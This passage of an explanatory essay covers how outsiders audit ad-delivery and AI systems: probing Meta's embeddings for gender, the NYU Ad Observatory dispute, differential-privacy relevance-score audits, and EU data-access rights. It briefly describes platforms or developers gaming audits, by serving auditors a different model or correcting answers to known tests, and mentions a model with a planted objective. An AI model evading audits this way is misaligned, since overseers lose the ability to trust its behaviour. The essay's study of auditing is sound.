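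Meta's correction for housing ads probably relies on information about gender in the viewer's embedding, so it is evidence that the embedding is associated with gender, but not that the models that predict clicks use that information. Meta could test whether they do, without showing anyone an ad, by training a probe on the embeddings of people who had stated their gender, ablating the direction the probe found, and recalculating the predictions for past auctions. If the predicted click rates for the haulage firm's job ad were 1.2% for men and 1.0% for women before the change, and 1.1% for both afterwards, that direction would account for the gap. If the gap remained, the model would have another way to distinguish men from women.

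Meta has records of who clicked on scam ads, so the same test could use that group instead of men and women. Searching for unsuspected groups would require something like a sparse autoencoder, and its features would be harder to name than those in a language model. A reviewer would have to study the viewing histories of the people for whom a feature was most active, rather than read texts. That would intrude on their privacy, and the histories might not reveal what those people had in common.

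## What outside auditors are allowed to see

Meta could run the tests just described because it has the embeddings, the click records and the history of its auctions. Outsiders have an advertiser's account or whatever volunteers agree to record, and this limited access has largely determined what each kind of audit could find. Researchers studying ad delivery could measure skew by age and gender because Facebook reported both to anyone who bought an ad, but they had to infer race from voter records and couldn't study people who click on scams.

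The workarounds have drawbacks. Voter records cover only a few traits, and *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) points out that the people listed in them never agreed to take part in an experiment. Browser extensions rely on volunteers but record only what appears on a computer, and 98.3% of Facebook's users use its phone app. The panel study of 132 people therefore missed any ads its participants saw on their phones.

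A company that wanted to treat test ads differently could probably identify them, because the voter files are public and published papers describe the audit methods in detail. Auditors with ordinary accounts depend on the company not doing this and on it letting them keep their accounts.

### The Ad Observatory dispute

In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who ran the Ad Observatory, a project on political advertising. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw, along with Facebook's explanations for showing them.

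Clark (2021) set out the company's case in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, writing that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected usernames and links to profiles, including information about people who had never installed it. Facebook had warned the researchers in the summer of 2020, before they launched the tool, and that October it gave them 45 days to stop. It later offered them its own data on how advertisers had targeted ads during the 2020 US elections, but they declined.

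Facebook had reason to be careful. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* reports that company spokesman Andy Stone said Facebook had paid a $5 billion fine to the Federal Trade Commission because a developer had scraped data in the name of research. He was referring to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Also, a volunteer who agrees to share what is on their own screen can't consent for a friend whose post appears there.

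The argument was much weaker for this tool. Tech Policy Press replied that the people who hadn't consented were advertisers, whose ads Facebook already kept in a public archive. A U.S. Senate (2021) letter to the company said that independent researchers had confirmed that the extension collected nothing outside the frame of an ad. Vincent (2021) reported in *Facebook’s ban of third-party researchers ‘deeply concerning’* that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and had audited the tool's privacy, called Facebook's justification "wrong". Some advertisers are private individuals, so some concern about consent remains, but copying their public ads is very different from harvesting users' personal data.

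Clark had also written that Facebook acted in line with its privacy programme under the FTC's order. Samuel Levine, the acting director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and that Facebook had since acknowledged this.

The data Facebook offered may well have been more comprehensive, as Clark claimed, but researchers who use only a company's data can't easily tell what is missing. Imana and colleagues recount that Facebook accidentally made errors in data it gave researchers through another programme, Social Science One, that undermined the resulting studies. A separately collected dataset, even a smaller one, can expose such errors.

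Researchers kept using browser extensions after the dispute, and the panel study began recording ads with one three months later. However, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Twitter withdrew its free research API, a channel through which software can request data, in 2023, and that Meta closed its CrowdTangle transparency tool in 2024. Both mainly covered public posts, so losing them hurt research on what spreads online more than research on ad delivery.

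### Asking the platform for its scores

Delivery studies try to infer how relevant a platform thinks an ad is to different people. In 2019, Facebook showed advertisers a relevance score from 1 to 10, according to *Discrimination through optimization*, but it gave one score for an ad's whole target audience. Imana and colleagues propose that platforms let approved auditors see how the scores differ between groups, in four steps:

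1. The auditor uploads an ad or post and a separate list of people for each group. These can be volunteers who have stated their gender or race, or a sample that the platform provides.
2. The platform calculates a relevance score for each person with the model it normally uses. It holds temporary factors, such as the time of day, constant.
3. The platform counts how many people in each group fall within each range of scores. It adds random noise to every count and returns only the noisy counts.
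4. The auditor compares the groups.

The noise is there because scores can reveal private facts. If the platform gives someone a high score for an ad about disability support, for example, that person may be disabled. The platform draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which usually gives small numbers and occasionally large ones. A privacy setting, ε, determines its size:

Average size of the noise = 1 ÷ ε

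This satisfies differential privacy, a standard under which adding or removing any one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. The result therefore reveals very little about whether that person took part or what their score was.

Suppose an auditor recruits 1,000 men and 1,000 women who are all qualified to drive lorries, and uploads the haulage firm's job ad. The platform gives 300 of the men and 240 of the women a score in the top range, a gap of six percentage points. If ε is 0.1, the noise raises or lowers each count by an average of ten people, and one person's participation can make any given result at most about 10.5% more likely. The platform might return counts of 309 and 233. The auditor would then calculate a gap of 7.6 points, which is close enough to the true gap to reveal the problem.

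The noise is the same size for lists of any length, so it matters less for longer ones. With 4,000 people in each group, ten people would be only a quarter of a percentage point. Imana and colleagues calculate that, for a job ad, an auditor would typically need about four times as many people as without the noise, and never more than 6.34 times as many.

This method would remove the main uncertainty in Lambrecht and Tucker's study of science ads. The platform calculates the scores without running an auction, so rival advertisers' bids can't cause a gap between men and women. The auditor can also include only qualified people, which answers part of the relevance objection.

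This method is less suitable for a wide search, because each question reveals a little more about the same people. To test ten ads while keeping the total ε at 0.1, the auditor would have to limit each test to an ε of 0.01. The noise would then average 100 people, or ten percentage points on a list of 1,000, which could easily hide the six-point gap. The method could test a suspicion about people who click on scams, if enough of them volunteered, but not hundreds of possible categories at once.

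*P2NIA* (2025) proposes a way around this limit. The platform releases a single privacy-protected dataset, which the auditor can analyse repeatedly without further loss of privacy. However, the auditor never queries the model directly and so depends even more on the platform's honesty.

Imana and colleagues' design also requires trusting the platform, which could run a different model for auditors or report false counts. They argue that legal penalties would discourage this, and cite the consequences for Volkswagen when it broke emissions rules. But independent road tests helped expose Volkswagen, which is a good reason to keep running ordinary test ads as well. The reviewer in the Meta settlement ran no test ads and relied on Meta's own counts.

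### Europe's right of access

Imana and colleagues' proposal needs a platform's cooperation, which the European Union's Digital Services Act may compel. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that the Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population visits each month. Article 40 requires these companies to share data with researchers. Article 40(12) covers public data, and Article 40(4) lets researchers vetted by a regulator request non-public data.

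The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out how the second route works and gives examples of what researchers can request. Several would fill gaps in the evidence about learned categories:

| Data that researchers can request | Question it could help to answer |
|---|---|
| Cost per click and other ad prices | Did women miss a job ad because they cost more to reach? |
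| What each person saw and engaged with | Did people see more scam ads after clicking on one? |
| Results of A/B tests | Had the company already measured a harm? |
| Data used to personalise recommendations | Does the system's information about people separate them along a harmful line? |

The examples don't include a model's weights or its embeddings of users, but under the regulation the types of data may change over time. An embedding is arguably data used to personalise recommendations, so a researcher could reasonably ask for one. A company can't automatically refuse on commercial grounds, but it can ask for stricter conditions, such as a secure environment where researchers analyse the data but can't take it away. Such conditions seem reasonable for access to people's viewing histories, which are far more sensitive than the ads that the New York University extension copied.

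Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and study a systemic risk in the EU. A newspaper would probably not qualify, although journalists found many of the harmful categories in Facebook's menu. The regulator in the country where the platform is based, which is Ireland for most large platforms, makes the final decision.

The second route has produced no data so far. It opened in October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports a Commission official saying that no researcher had yet obtained access but that the process was improving. Regulators had still approved no applications by mid-September,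 according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which recounts a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller found these superficial, so researchers have to guess what to request. They also need a separate application for each platform.

The route for public data has been in use longer, with mixed results. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that platforms have rejected applications by interpreting the law narrowly, and that the data they supply can differ from what users see. The Commission has enforced these rules by fining X and accepting commitments from AliExpress, an online marketplace.

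Peers notes that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. Researchers can therefore use Article 40 to study at least one widely used AI system.

### Access to frontier models

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had a separate power to evaluate general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Article 92 allows it to request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and to appoint independent experts. The article doesn't give other researchers a right to examine a model.

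Source code alone would reveal little about learned categories, which are in the weights. While lobbying on a draft of the Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google was probably right about code in this case, but the fact that learned categories are in the weights is an argument for giving auditors the weights.

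In January 2024, outside evaluators of leading private models had only black-box access and limited documentation, as far as Casper and colleagues could tell from public information. Black-box access was still the norm in 2026, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. In their hiring tests, Karvonen and Marks could alter the internal activity of open-weight models but not of the commercial models, to which they had only black-box access. Some evaluators get a model early, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it tested a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, but early access doesn't necessarily include the weights or training data.

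Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access falls short because an auditor can find failures but can't try every input to prove there are none. The auditor also can't study a model separately from any filter that screens its answers, so the filter might hide a harmful association that remains in the model. And a developer that knows which tests an auditor will use can correct the answers to those tests without fixing the cause.

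Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model treats liberal and conservative users differently. If a classifier can't tell the two groups apart using the model's internal activity, that is stronger evidence of equal treatment than similar answers to both groups. The strength of this evidence depends on the classifier, because a simple one may miss a distinction that the model can make.

Training data helps an auditor find the cause of a problem. For instance, the researchers who investigated Claude Opus 4.6's answers in Russian needed the data to confirm their explanation. In the earlier test with a planted objective, the one team that failed had neither the model's weights nor its training data.

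*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it provides evidence of how a system behaves in practice, works on any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since a minimum need not be sufficient. Paired applications can show whether a screening model penalises Black applicants, but deeper access is more useful for finding out why.

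Developers object that deeper access could leak their trade secrets or the model itself, which others might then misuse. Casper and colleagues suggest several safeguards. Auditors could test their analyses on a mock model, then send them to run on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights. They could also work at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors work on site, under confidentiality and independence rules like those for financial auditors. Developers already trust this information to employees whom competitors regularly try to hire.

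These safeguards wouldn't remove the risk entirely. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some calculations would let an auditor reconstruct the weights without copying them, and that the problem of designing an API that is both flexible and secure is still unsolved. They propose a process for settling disputes over particular requests, so that a developer could object to a risky one without blocking the whole audit.

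An auditor of an ad platform might need to read users' viewing histories, and protecting the model's weights would not protect those users' privacy. Giving the auditor only counts with noise added would protect it, but the auditor could then no longer see the histories.
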